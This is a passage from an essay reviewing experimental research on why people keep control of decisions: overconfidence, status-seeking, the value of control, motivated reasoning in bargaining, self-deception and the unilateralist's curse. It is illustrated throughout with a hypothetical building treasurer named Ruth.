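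The groups' leniency is relevant to the third test, whether feedback corrects the belief, but doesn't settle it. Kennedy and colleagues studied how other people respond once they know the truth, not whether the overconfident person changes her mind. If her group keeps treating her as an authority, she gets little reason to doubt that she is one. She could then stay sincerely mistaken for years without any motive to protect the belief.

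### Social class

Groups that mistake confidence for competence may also give more to people who already have more. *The Social Advantage of Miscalibrated Individuals* (Belmi, Neale and colleagues, 2019) examined this in four studies with 152,661 participants, almost all of them small-business owners in Mexico applying for loans. As part of the application, they played a memory game, saying whether each picture matched the one before it, and then estimated how they ranked among applicants on a scale from 1 to 100. Applicants with more education, a higher income and a higher opinion of their place in society overrated their rank more.

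With so many people, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant. In a sample of 150,000, a correlation of just 0.01 would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 samples. The large sample therefore makes it very unlikely that the link is a fluke, but it doesn't show how much class matters. Short tests are a problem here too. Educated applicants might be better at such games than twenty rounds can show, in which case some of their apparent overconfidence would be justified. Belmi and colleagues partly addressed this in a later study, where they found the same link on a task at which people of higher class had no advantage.

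The final study tested whether the link extended to hiring. The researchers gave 236 students a 15-question trivia quiz and asked how they thought they had done compared with the others. A week later, the students returned for a mock job interview on video. According to TherapyToronto's *Study looks at effects of social class on confidence*, more than 900 people recruited online each watched one interview and rated the applicant's competence. Higher-class students were more overconfident about the quiz, and the more overconfident students seemed more competent and more worth hiring. Belmi said that the higher-class students were on average "no better at the trivia test than their lower-class counterparts".

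Selection explains this result well, because the judges rewarded a manner that is more common among the well-off, and no student had to aim at an advantage over poorer applicants. But the study can't show how much of the advantage comes from overconfidence, since students from richer families may also differ in accent, clothes or practice at being interviewed. To isolate overconfidence, researchers would have to raise it in randomly chosen students of the same background and then film the interviews.

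### Does a wish for status produce the overconfidence?

The last two of the 2012 studies suggest that wanting status may contribute to overconfidence. This weakens the reading, compatible with the evidence so far, that overconfident people make an honest mistake and receive status they never sought. In one study, Anderson and colleagues found that people who wanted status more were also more overconfident. In the other, they tried to change how much people wanted status. Some participants imagined starting a job at a prestigious company with good prospects of promotion, while others imagined losing their keys and finding them again. The job story made people want status more, and they also rated themselves higher on qualities such as intelligence, critical thinking and the ability to work in a team.

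This is an example of the second test, which is whether belief changes when the stakes change. The stories were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been equally intelligent and equally good at teamwork on average. But one group rated itself higher. The rationalisation account predicts this difference, whereas the misplaced-confidence account predicts none.

But reading about a successful career in the experiment might have improved people's opinion of themselves directly, by reminding them of their achievements, and the stronger wish for status could be a side effect. A better comparison would be a story about an equally pleasant success that brings no rank. Nobody checked the ratings against a test, either, and the qualities rated were vague. Logg, Haran and Moore found that motivation mattered most for vague qualities like these. A wish for status may therefore affect Ruth's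 belief that she is "good with people" more than her belief about how many invoices she enters correctly.

Belmi and colleagues found the same motive in their American data, where people of higher class wanted high rank more than others did, and this desire statistically accounted for part of their greater overconfidence. Their advantage therefore looks less accidental than it does from the interviews alone. However, the researchers did not experimentally change how much people wanted high rank, so overconfidence may instead cause the desire. People who think highly of themselves may want high rank because they think they would deserve it.

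### Overconfidence and the pursuit of leadership

The last possibility is close to the theory that Mayoral, Ronay and Oostrom (2024) set out to test in *Overconfidence and the Pursuit of High-Status Positions*. They propose that overconfidence makes people want status, because people need to confirm what they believe about themselves, and holding an important post can confirm an inflated opinion of one's own competence. Anderson and colleagues had argued the reverse, that wanting status makes people overconfident.

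In their first study, Mayoral and colleagues gave 155 American online workers a general-knowledge test that measured overconfidence. They then told the workers that the study was over and that they could apply to lead teams of five in future studies. A leader would make the team's final decision and earn double pay. Applicants had to spend about half an hour on selection tests, only 5% would succeed, and the rest would get nothing. The researchers report that in this study and a second one, overconfident people were more likely to pursue leadership positions.

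Overconfidence can produce that result even if overconfident people want status no more than others do. Suppose the post is worth $20 to each worker, and they could earn $3 by spending the half hour on something else. Applying is worthwhile for anyone who thinks their chance of selection is above 3/20, or 15%. A worker who correctly puts his chance at 5% should not apply, but one who values the post equally and wrongly puts her chance at 30% should. Overconfident people will therefore volunteer more for posts that depend on ability, and a group that fills its posts from volunteers will end up with more overconfident people in them. The double pay also makes it hard to know whether applicants wanted the leadership role or the money.

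Mayoral and colleagues' other finding fits less well with the idea that overconfident people gain status without aiming at it. They distinguish two ways of rising in a group. Prestige comes from skill and help that others admire, while dominance involves intimidation, manipulation or the selfish use of shared resources. In two further studies, overconfident people leaned towards dominance over prestige. The researchers suggest this is because prestige depends on doing the job well, which an overconfident person may fail to do, while intimidation works even for someone who performs badly.

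A person who only wanted the roof mended would have little reason to intimidate her neighbours or hide information from them. If overconfident people do rise by doing these things, many of them must want more than a good result for the group. Still, someone can be forceful because she is sure she is right, and observers may not be able to tell this from a wish to dominate. The dominant group members in Anderson and Kilduff's study gained influence by seeming competent, which is closer to prestige than to dominance, although the prestige was unearned.

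One of the two dominance studies examined pairs of supervisors and subordinates in real workplaces. It found an indirect effect in which overconfident subordinates tended to be more dominant, and supervisors tended to expect dominant subordinates to rise. The size of this effect is calculated by multiplying the strengths of the two links, which assumes that the causes run in this order but doesn't test whether they do. Ambition could produce all three by making a subordinate overrate herself, push others aside and impress her supervisor. The study also measured supervisors' expectations, not who was later promoted.

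Overconfidence and power may each increase the other. Mayoral and colleagues cite experiments by Fast and colleagues in which people made to feel powerful became more confident in their own competence. Ruth may have taken on the accounts because she overrated herself a little, and six years of neighbours asking for her permission may have made her overrate herself much more. A researcher who met her only now would find overconfidence, power and perhaps a taste for control, but could not tell from these which came first.

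### Confidence before an audience

All of this assumes that people who act overconfident also feel overconfident. Alex Van Zant compared expressed and felt confidence in *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)* (2021), which reports four experiments and a survey of professional advisers. Advisers expressed more overconfidence than people who made the same judgements privately. They deliberately expressed more confidence than they privately felt when they knew others would assess their competence and when looking competent was to their advantage. Neither self-deception nor a wish to help explained the difference.

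The stakes changed what advisers said but not what they believed, which is what the self-interest account predicts on the second test. This conflicts with a simple reading of the job-story experiment, in which a wish for status seemed to change how people saw themselves. The results may differ because Van Zant's advisers were making judgements that turn out right or wrong, while the readers of the job story were rating themselves on vague qualities. Some of those readers may also have just been presenting themselves favourably on the questionnaire.

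Self-interest does not explain all of the advisers' overconfidence, because they were overconfident in private too. Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time, privately thinks she is right 70% of the time, and tells her clients 78%. She adds the last eight points to impress her clients. The first ten are a sincere error, which may be an honest mistake or an older rationalisation. An experiment that changes only the audience can't distinguish between these two explanations.

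On the third test, advisers kept exaggerating even after the people they advised had punished them for it. Someone who had sincerely misjudged her accuracy should become more careful after being punished, provided she understood why. An adviser who already knows she is exaggerating learns nothing new about her accuracy, only that clients may punish exaggeration. Van Zant's advisers seem to have thought exaggerating was worth the punishment, or to have expected the next client to be easier to impress.

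## Keeping a decision that could be handed to someone better

Van Zant's advisers freely exaggerated their confidence, which can have little downside. Keeping a decision, however, can cost money, and the amount people give up shows how much they want to keep it. But someone may keep a decision because she thinks she will do better than someone else, or because she likes being the one who decides. To measure that liking, the *v* in Ruth's decision rule, researchers have to find out how likely she thinks each of them is to be right, and they have to do this before offering her the choice.

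### Betting on oneself or on a partner

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, did this with 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware. Each participant would take a quiz of ten logic questions, and an anonymous partner would take a different quiz. In the main version, participants first saw every question from both quizzes for 15 seconds. Before they knew about any bets, they estimated the chance that they would answer their own questions correctly and the chance that their partner would answer theirs. Then they chose ten times between a bet that paid $20 if they got a particular question right and a bet that paid $20 if their partner got a different question right. They could see their estimates while choosing, but not the questions.

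The researchers set up the payments so that participants were most likely to win if they stated their real beliefs. Suppose Ruth thinks she has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. A computer draws a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is lower than her estimate, she gets $20 for a correct answer. If it is higher, she gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of paying $20. If she claims 80% and the number is 70, she has to rely on her own 60% chance when she could have had a 70% ticket. If she claims 40% and the number is 50, she gets a 50% ticket instead of her 60% chance.

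People who judged everyone accurately and wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time. The participants did so 59.9% of the time. If they had always taken the bet they had rated more likely to pay, they would have bet on themselves 56.3% of the time. Owens and colleagues therefore attribute about two-thirds of the excess to overconfidence and about a third to a "control premium", the money people give up to keep control of their own earnings.

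| Choices | Bet on themselves | Expected from their estimates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.9% | 56.3% | 3.6 points |
| Estimates for self and partner within 10 points | 65.8% | 53.8% | 12.0 points |
| Participants who knew most about their partner | 59.7% | 59.3% | 0.4 points |

On average, participants overestimated their own scores on a ten-question quiz by about two questions. But they overestimated their partners' scores almost as much, so only the small difference between the two errors could affect their bets.

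The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets, depending on the calculation. In Ruth's terms, *v* was between 0.03 and 0.06. With a *v* that small, she would still hand decisions to Tom if she knew he was right ten percentage points more often. Participants almost always chose the better bet when their estimates differed by more than 20 points, and 57 of the 83 who had a chance to keep control at a cost never did. Part of the effect came from ties, where betting on oneself cost nothing.

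The split between overconfidence and control also depends on the procedure. Another 22 participants looked at the two questions and chose without estimating any chances, and they bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. The rate expected from the other participants' estimates was 56.3%, so the share due to control rises from about a third to 58%. The published version, *The Control Premium* (2014), reports almost the same figures, 64.9% and 56.4%, as its main result. Owens and colleagues suspect that people are embarrassed to choose a bet that their own estimates show is worse. But people who never had to estimate their partner's chances may also have thought less about those chances, in which case some of the extra self-reliance would come from misjudging the partner rather than from liking control.

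People also know less about a partner's ability than about their own, so they may avoid betting on the partner because the odds are unclear. To test this, the researchers told 26 participants how their partner had done on an earlier quiz, how many previous participants had answered each question correctly, and how confident the partner was. The gap between choices and estimates almost disappeared, as the last row of the table shows. However, the average of the premiums calculated for each person was no smaller than in the other groups. A few people who repeatedly preferred their partner's bet had narrowed the overall gap. The experiment had too few participants to show how much of the premium comes from a dislike of unclear odds.

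### When a liking for control looks like confidence

Paying for estimates in this way makes an honest estimate the best choice only if people care about nothing but money. If Ruth also enjoys winning through her own effort, she can get more chances to do that by giving a higher estimate. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, worked out how much higher it would be.

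Let *p* be Ruth's real belief that she will succeed and *r* the belief she reports. Let *c* be the extra enjoyment of winning through her own performance, as a fraction of the value of the prize. She bets on herself with probability *r*, which is worth *p*(1 + *c*). Otherwise she gets a lottery ticket, whose chance of winning is on average halfway between *r* and 1. Her expected payoff is

*r* × *p*(1 + *c*) + (1 − *r*) × (1 + *r*)/2,

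and this is highest when *r* = *p*(1 + *c*). If *c* is zero, she reports her real belief. If *c* is 0.2 and she believes that she has a 50% chance, she reports 60%.

This could lead researchers to think someone is overconfident when she actually likes having control. Suppose Ruth correctly gives herself a 50% chance and Tom a 55% chance, and *c* is 0.2. She reports 60% for herself and 55% for Tom, then bets on herself. She is giving up money for control, but she seems overconfident and interested only in money.

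Benoît and colleagues tested for this with 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich, who estimated their chance of finishing in the top half on a logic quiz. One group faced the usual choice between a bet on themselves and a lottery. For the other group, the alternative to the quiz bet depended on how well they had done on an earlier memory task, with the odds adjusted to match the first group's lottery. People in the second group could win only through their own performance, so they had no reason to inflate their estimates for the sake of control. Their average estimate was 54.5%, compared with 64.2% in the first group. (These averages leave out people who did very badly on the memory task, because the adjustment did not work for them.)

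An accurate average would have been 50%, so the standard method found 14.2 points of overconfidence. At least 9.7 of those points disappeared when both bets were on oneself. The researchers conclude that at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence was deliberate overstatement. The students were judging one kind of quiz after seeing sample questions, so the result doesn't show that people in general are barely overconfident. But studies using the standard method may overstate how much people misjudge themselves.

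The students also estimated their chances on five of the questions from the earlier American experiment. On these, the standard method raised their estimates by only three percentage points, which Benoît and colleagues describe as a relatively small distortion. It may still matter a good deal, because the American participants rated their own chances only about four points higher than their partners', judging by the averages in the appendix of the 2012 paper. If they also inflated their own estimates by three points, a liking for control could explain much of what Owens and colleagues counted as overconfidence. This comparison is rough because it combines results from different participants.

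The word "control" may also be misleading. In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues paid some people for finishing in the bottom half, so their winnings still depended on their own performance. These people seemed to dislike such a bet about as much as others liked betting on success. The researchers accept that this experiment alone allows other interpretations, but together with the first it suggests that people want successes they can credit to themselves. If so, Ruth should be keener to keep the decisions she expects to get right than those she expects to get wrong.

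A wish for control might also lead people to sincerely overrate themselves, as the rationalisation account predicts. The American participants filled in a questionnaire about how much they like to be in control. Those who scored high on it overestimated their quiz results by 2.7 questions, compared with 1.7 for the others, but were no more willing to pay for control. They also did worse on the quiz, which may explain part of the difference in overestimation, because people who score below their usual level through bad luck look overconfident. Some of them may also have knowingly given high estimates for the pleasure of betting on themselves.

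### Authority over someone else

The partners in these experiments answered the same questions whatever the participants chose, so no participant had power over their partner. In Fehr, Herz and Wilkening's *The Lure of Authority* (2012), one participant, the "principal", could keep or give up the right to pick a card that determined her own payment and that of another participant, the "agent". One card paid the principal 40 points and another paid the agent 40, but both lay face down among 33 worthless ones. A face-up card paid each of them 10. Both participants could pay to increase their chance of seeing all the cards, and the one without the right to choose could recommend a card to the other.

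In two of the four versions, the agent's favourite card also paid the principal 35 points. If both searched as much as economic theory predicts, every principal would have done better by giving the agent the right to choose. He would search harder if he knew he could take his favourite card, and at worst she would get 35 points instead of 40. Principals handed over the right in only 35.5% of rounds in one version and 42.7% in the other. When they did, they earned on average 30% more in the first version and 45% more in the second than when they kept it. The agents also earned more in the second version.

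The principals were not simply confused about the game. When the agent's favourite card paid them only 20 points, and keeping control was the better choice, they kept it about 85% of the time. They also didn't expect agents to be lazy. The researchers asked them how hard they thought the agent would search with and without the right to choose, and given those expectations, the principals would have gained by handing over the right in 68% and 92% of the cases where they kept it.

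This game left little room for overconfidence, because picking a card took no skill and everyone could look up how much each level of search would raise their chances. Principals might still have felt luckier when they were in charge (psychologists call this error the illusion of control), but the researchers did not ask about that. If principals did feel this way, experience should have corrected it. Fehr and colleagues ran a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for handing over control. Principals handed it over increasingly often during the first half, but still only 56.5% of the time in the last 25 rounds.

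Being overruled seems to have put principals off giving up the right to choose. Suppose a principal gives up that right, sees all the cards, and then watches the agent take the one that pays her 35 points. She gets the same amount as a principal who never saw the cards, but she knows which card would have paid her 40. Principals who had been overruled in this way were less likely to give up the right in the next round than those who got the 35 points without seeing the cards. In a survey after the game, principals rated the outcome 4.6 out of 7 if they had been overruled and 6.0 if they hadn't seen the cards, although the payment was the same.

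Fehr and colleagues suggest that people hold on to authority partly to avoid regret, a different motive from the hunger for power usually associated with the self-interest account. Ruth might keep choosing the builders because she dreads watching Tom hire a bad one after she had found a better one. But the wish to avoid regret, like any other value she places on control, makes her keep decisions that she knows Tom would make better.

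### Turning down a better adviser

The fourth test is whether people hand over a decision to someone they think is better at it. Owens's participants usually did, at least when the difference was large. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) found people much more reluctant. Fifty participants repeatedly guessed which of two shapes would win them £10, or in some rounds save them from losing £10. The outcomes were random, so everyone was right about half the time. After 120 practice rounds, they could leave each guess to a computer program, whose success rate and fee they could see.

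Delegating was the better choice half the time, but participants did it in only 29% of rounds. When the program offered a better expected result even after its fee, they still made the guess themselves 47% of the time in the rounds with gains. When it offered a worse one, they delegated only 5% of the time. They were slightly overconfident, believing they guessed correctly 57% of the time, but this explains little of their behaviour. Even when delegating was the better choice by their own estimates of their accuracy, they failed to do it 44% of the time.

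Participants were as likely to delegate as not only when the program offered about £2.50 more than they thought they could win on their own. With a £10 prize, this makes *v* about 0.25, several times higher than in the quiz experiment. Much of the difference may arise because some people dislike paying fees or distrust computer programs, not because they value control. The partner in the quiz experiment was human and charged nothing.

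Participants accurately estimated how often they had made the right choice about delegating, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue from this that they knew they were losing money. But participants could know that they got about a quarter of these choices wrong without knowing which ones, so their estimates are weak evidence that they consciously paid for control on any particular guess. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, in which Bartling, Fehr and Herz used a different design and likewise found that people value the right to decide beyond the results it brings. Benoît and colleagues caution that this study, too, assumed that a liking for control did not distort its measurements.

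All of this suggests that overconfidence is not the whole explanation. Someone who only wanted the best result would not keep a decision from a person she rated higher, yet some participants in every experiment did. But overconfidence and a liking for control can also work together. Suppose Ruth is right 60% of the time but thinks she is right 66% of the time, and *v* is 0.05. Tom is right 70% of the time, and she knows it. Overconfidence alone would put her at 0.66, and a liking for control alone would put her at 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. Both are below Tom's 0.70, so in either case she would hand over the decision. With both, she reaches 0.66 + 0.05 = 0.71 and keeps it. We can't say what percentage of her control comes from each, because she would have handed over the decision if either had been missing.

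### After someone has kept control

Once Ruth has control, the other owners may stop trying to make good decisions. In Fehr and colleagues' experiment, whoever had the right to choose searched harder than theory predicted. Depending on the version, 30% to 50% of those without it did not search at all, although a little searching cost almost nothing and would usually have been profitable. Ruth's neighbours may likewise stop reading the accounts because she will decide anyway. After six years, she may know more about the building than anyone else. Her belief that she decides best could then be correct, even if it was false when she took over, so a test of her calibration would show no error.

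Power can make people surer of their own competence, as in the experiments by Fast and colleagues, and it may also change how they see others. A powerful person might see less need to ask for advice if she assumes that everyone else wants what she wants. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Presumptuous Power Holder* describes two studies of this tendency by Jennifer Overbeck and Vitaliya Droutman. They call it self-anchoring, which means using one's own traits and attitudes as a guide to other people's.

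In the first study, 50 students thought about a group in which they were either a leader or an ordinary member, and rated how well 90 traits described themselves and the group. The leaders judged the group's traits faster, and relied on their own traits mainly when those traits were negative. In the second study, 90 people wrote about having power over someone, being under someone's power, or going to the grocery store. They then tried to identify emotions from photographs of eyes. Powerful participants in a bad mood were more likely than powerless ones to see negative emotions that were not there.

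These studies only weakly support the idea that Ruth would come to mistake her own wishes for her neighbours'. The groups were small, and the effects appeared mainly for negative traits and moods. Overbeck and Droutman also acknowledge that the difference might arise because people without power rely on themselves less, rather than because people with power rely on themselves more. Remembering a time in charge for a few minutes may also have little in common with signing the cheques for six years.

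## Believing what it pays to believe

In the experiments on control, researchers compared people's choices with their estimates of their own and others' abilities. But a wish for money or control may already have distorted those estimates, as the rationalisation account predicts. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people a stake and checking whether their beliefs shift in its favour.

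### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran experiments based on a real injury claim from Texas, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned one participant in each pair to play the motorcyclist and the other to play the driver, and gave both the same 27 pages of case materials. Each participant privately guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a bonus for a close guess. The two then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement.

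Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and each side owed $25,000 in fees, according to the economist David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). A motorcyclist who held out to the end therefore kept only $5,560, while the driver lost $55,560. (Participants received a dollar in cash for every $10,000.)

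On average, motorcyclists guessed an award almost twice as high as drivers did, and pairs whose guesses were far apart were more likely to end up in court. This alone doesn't show that biased beliefs kept pairs from settling, because stubborn people might both guess in their own favour and bargain hard. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) addressed this problem by varying when participants learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the case, and others learned them just before bargaining, after they had read the case and guessed the award.

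When participants knew their roles from the start, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after guessing, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. That smaller gap must have arisen by chance. Both groups had the same documents, the same bonus for accuracy and the same reason to bargain hard. They differed only in whether they had a side while they were forming an opinion. The experiment therefore meets the second test, which is whether beliefs change with what people stand to gain.

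The belief also cost people money. At the start, a motorcyclist who expects the judge to award *M* should accept anything above *M* − $25,000, because going to court would cost $25,000 in fees. A driver who expects an award of *D* should pay anything up to *D* + $25,000. Both can therefore gain from a deal if *M* − *D* is less than $50,000. In a later experiment, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) found an average gap of $41,800 among pairs who failed to settle, compared with $6,562 among those who settled. Since $41,800 is less than $50,000, at least some of the pairs who failed would have gained from a deal even by their own estimates. Settling saves less once some of the fees have been paid, which may partly explain why they failed. People's beliefs about fairness also favoured their own side, and a driver who thinks $15,000 is fair may refuse to pay $30,000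 even when refusing costs more.

The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the comparison in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). Pairs who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner considered the replication successful, although their statistical analysis favoured a model with no effect. They found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their roles early. This fits the view in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

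The 1997 experiment also tested a remedy. Before bargaining, some of the participants, who were business students, listed the weaknesses in their own case. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Their guesses differed by less than $5,000 on average, compared with more than $20,000 for the others, and their legal costs were about half as high.

On the third test, a reward for accuracy did not remove the error, but a short writing task largely did. The participants must have had the facts they needed and given them too little weight. The instructions also warned them that judges often disappoint people on their side, and this warning might have changed their guesses directly. But in earlier experiments by Babcock and colleagues, telling people about the bias made no difference. People expected their opponents to have it and seemed to think they were immune.

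### Self-deception as a way to persuade others

Someone who sincerely believes she has a strong case may also argue it better. In 2011, William von Hippel, a psychologist, and Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Liars may give themselves away by seeming nervous, trying too hard to control their behaviour, or struggling to keep their story straight. People who believe what they are saying avoid these problems, and if someone discovers that they were wrong, they can truthfully say they made a mistake.

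In *Deception and Self-Deception*, the economists Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested this theory directly. They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. After the test, half the participants learned that they could earn €15 later by convincing "employers", played by other participants, that they had done well. All 288 then estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group. The researchers paid them in a way meant to reward honest estimates and told them that nobody else would see their answers.

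Half of the participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. People who expected to persuade an employer estimated 62.0% on average, while the others estimated 57.8%. This difference lost statistical significance if the researchers left out one person who had estimated only 5%. They then repeated this part of the experiment with 400 people and found a larger difference, 60.8% compared with 54.4%.

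These estimates are better evidence of self-deception than the job-story experiment on status, in which participants rated themselves on vague qualities. They also count against the idea that people inherit a fixed high opinion of themselves. Participants were randomly assigned to meet an employer or not, so the two groups should have inherited equally high opinions on average.

To find out whether confidence helped, the researchers showed each candidate a black or red ball before the interviews. A black ball suggested that the candidate was in the top two, but the colour was misleading a quarter of the time. Each candidate then told four employers, face to face, how likely they were to be in the top two, and could state any percentage. The employers earned money for judging accurately. Among candidates who had done equally well, employers rated those who saw a black ball almost six percentage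 points higher than those who saw a red one.

Higher private confidence led to better ratings even after the researchers accounted for the percentage the candidate stated. Every ten extra points of private confidence added about three points to the rating. Someone who lied about her confidence would therefore have done slightly worse than someone who stated the same number and believed it. Von Hippel and Trivers would predict this result, which gives self-deception an advantage over the deliberate bluffing that did well in the models of contests.

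Critics have questioned both the idea of self-deception and the need for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes two paradoxes. If deceiving oneself is like deceiving someone else, the self-deceiver has to believe something and its opposite at once, and she has to carry out a plan to mislead herself without noticing the plan, or it will fail. Von Hippel and Trivers avoid both paradoxes by using the term for any biased way of gathering, interpreting or remembering information that favours what the person wants. The psychologist Robert Kurzban objected that this makes it unclear who is deceiving whom, since one part of the mind may just hold a useful false belief.

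Another objection is that most people are bad at spotting lies. In laboratory tests, they do only slightly better than chance, so a liar may have little to gain from believing her own story. Defenders of the theory reply that lies are unusually hard to catch in the laboratory, because people judge strangers and can't question them for long. Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to settle this by giving some employers three minutes of training in lie detection. If the theory is right, real confidence should matter more when the listener is better at spotting lies. But very few of the candidates who met trained employers had seen a misleading ball, so the researchers could not separate the effect of confidence from the effect of ability.

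### Debaters who believe their own side

Real lawyers also tend to predict that their own side will win, but they may have chosen the side they already thought was right. Competitive debaters usually don't choose their side. In 2022, Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi published a study of two international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assigned each team to argue for or against a motion. The debaters had about 15 minutes to prepare.

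By the time the debate began, the debaters' views had moved towards the side they had to defend. They were more likely to accept factual claims that supported it, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy, and more confident that their position was strong. Hearing the other side's arguments did not bring the two sides' beliefs back together.

The debaters were often in this situation, since they regularly argue for positions they did not choose and may well have to argue the opposite next time. But someone who spends 15 minutes thinking of arguments for one side also ends up with more arguments for it. Even if she doesn't care who wins, her belief may change because she overlooks how one-sided her preparation was.

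### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a convenient belief by avoiding information. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the best-known experiment on this in 2007. In the basic version, one person chose between option A, which paid her $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. About three-quarters chose B, the fair option.

In another version, A still paid the chooser $6 and B still paid her $5, but the stranger's payments were hidden. They were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, with A paying the stranger $5 and B paying $1. The chooser could find out with a free click, but 44% of people never clicked. When A was the option that paid the stranger less, only 38% of people chose B.

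Someone who doesn't click has no false belief about the odds. As far as she knows, the stranger gets $3 on average from either option, so taking the extra dollar for herself looks harmless and is a reasonable choice. The sign of a selfish motive is that she didn't find out more when doing so was free.

In 2023, Linh Vu, Ivan Soraperra and colleagues published a meta-analysis of such experiments, covering 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided the information. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it. If the whole difference came from those who avoided it, roughly two in five of them (15.6 out of 40) would have been generous had they known.

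Some people who stay ignorant may never have intended to be generous, so they had no use for the information. People who chose to find out were seven points more generous than people who received the information automatically, which suggests that generous people are more likely to look. Others may not click because they are in a hurry or don't think it matters. Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to know. People therefore aren't always looking for an excuse when they avoid information, but the extra selfish choices are hard to explain unless some people prefer not to know.

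Ruth could do something similar by never asking how Tom handled the accounts at his previous building. If anyone then asked her privately whether he would make a better treasurer, she could honestly say that she had seen no evidence of it.

### A hidden motive or different evidence?

A belief that favours the person who holds it may come from honest reasoning about lopsided evidence. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* mentions Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly's finding that husbands and wives overestimate their own share of jobs such as making breakfast and shopping for groceries. People see all of their own work but only some of their partner's.

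If Ruth and Tom each did 50 jobs for the building last year, and each remembers 40 of their own and 20 of the other's, each will claim two-thirds of the work. Their claims add up to 133%, although neither wants the credit. Ross and Sicoly found that spouses also tended to claim too much responsibility for bad things, such as starting arguments. If they were trying to look good, they would claim too little responsibility for those. Better memory for one's own actions explains why people claim too much of both the good and the bad.

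The lawsuit experiments partly rule out this explanation, because both sides received the same documents. But a role brings a point of view as well as a stake, so a participant who reads the case as the motorcyclist may look for the driver's mistakes because that seems to be her task, not because she wants the money. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated alleged cheating for either a university or the student. Their judgements favoured the side they worked for, although the researchers had told them to be fair and objective.

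Biased reading can't be the only cause, however. In Spamann's (2024) experiment with law students, more than half of those assigned to argue for one side in a mock Supreme Court case predicted that this side would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to oppose it. The difference was larger when students learned their side 30 minutes before the argument, after reading about the law, than when they learned it five days earlier, before the reading. People can evidently change their minds after reading. In the 1995 lawsuit experiment, by contrast, participants who learned their roles late had already written down a guess, which may have made them less likely to revise it.

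Schwardmann and van der Weele came closest to separating the effect of a motive from that of a point of view. Participants learned about the interviews only after the test, so expecting one could not have affected how hard they worked or what they saw during the test. They also had no opponent's case to ignore. But those who expected to meet an employer may have gone back over the test in their minds, looking for signs that they had done well, as people might before any interview. That would be motivated reasoning as Kunda describes it, because the motive would have affected which evidence came to mind.

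A motive and different evidence are therefore not always competing explanations. To show a motive is involved, researchers need to change what people stand to gain while keeping their role and the available evidence the same. For example, they could pay some candidates for convincing employers that they had done badly. If the wish to persuade drives the belief, these candidates should become less confident than the control group. If the prospect of an interview puts people in an optimistic mood, these candidates should become more confident.

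The Munich results suggest that the motive to persuade explains some of the overconfidence but not all of it. In the first experiment, people who expected to persuade an employer overestimated their chances by 12 points on average, compared with almost 8 for people with no such prospect. This difference doesn't fit the misplaced-confidence account, which predicts that the stake makes no difference. But about two-thirds of the overconfidence was present without the motive, and in the repeat about two-fifths was (4.4 of 10.8 points).

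This remaining overconfidence may be an honest mistake, or it may come from an older motive, such as a wish to think well of oneself. It might also not be a false belief, because Schwardmann and van der Weele let participants bet on their own performance, a method that Benoît and colleagues later showed can inflate estimates. By Benoît and colleagues' formula, someone who correctly puts her chance at 50%, but values a win through her own performance 16% more than a lottery win, would report 58%. It is harder to explain the difference between the two groups this way, because the prospect of an interview would have to increase the pleasure of winning a private bet.

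None of these participants gained lasting control, and beliefs in the Munich experiments moved by only four to six points. A shift that small would change who makes decisions in Ruth's building only if she already rated herself almost as highly as Tom.

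## Well-meaning people who act alone

A group can leave a decision to the wrong person even if nobody in it overrates herself, likes control or has anything to gain. Suppose Ruth, Tom and three other owners each have a key to the roof, which still leaks. Any of them could pour on a cheap sealant, and nobody could remove it afterwards. All five want only what is best for the building. The sealant would trap water and do £1,000 of damage, but nobody knows this, so each privately estimates its value. If four expect harm and Ruth expects a small benefit, she pours it on, deciding for all forty flats based on her estimate alone.

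Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people share a goal and each independently judges an action that any one of them can carry out. Even if their estimates of the action's value are right on average, a harmful action will happen too often, because the outcome depends on the highest estimate, not the average. The person who overrates the action most therefore gains influence over the decision, whether or not she wanted it.

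### How the risk grows with the group

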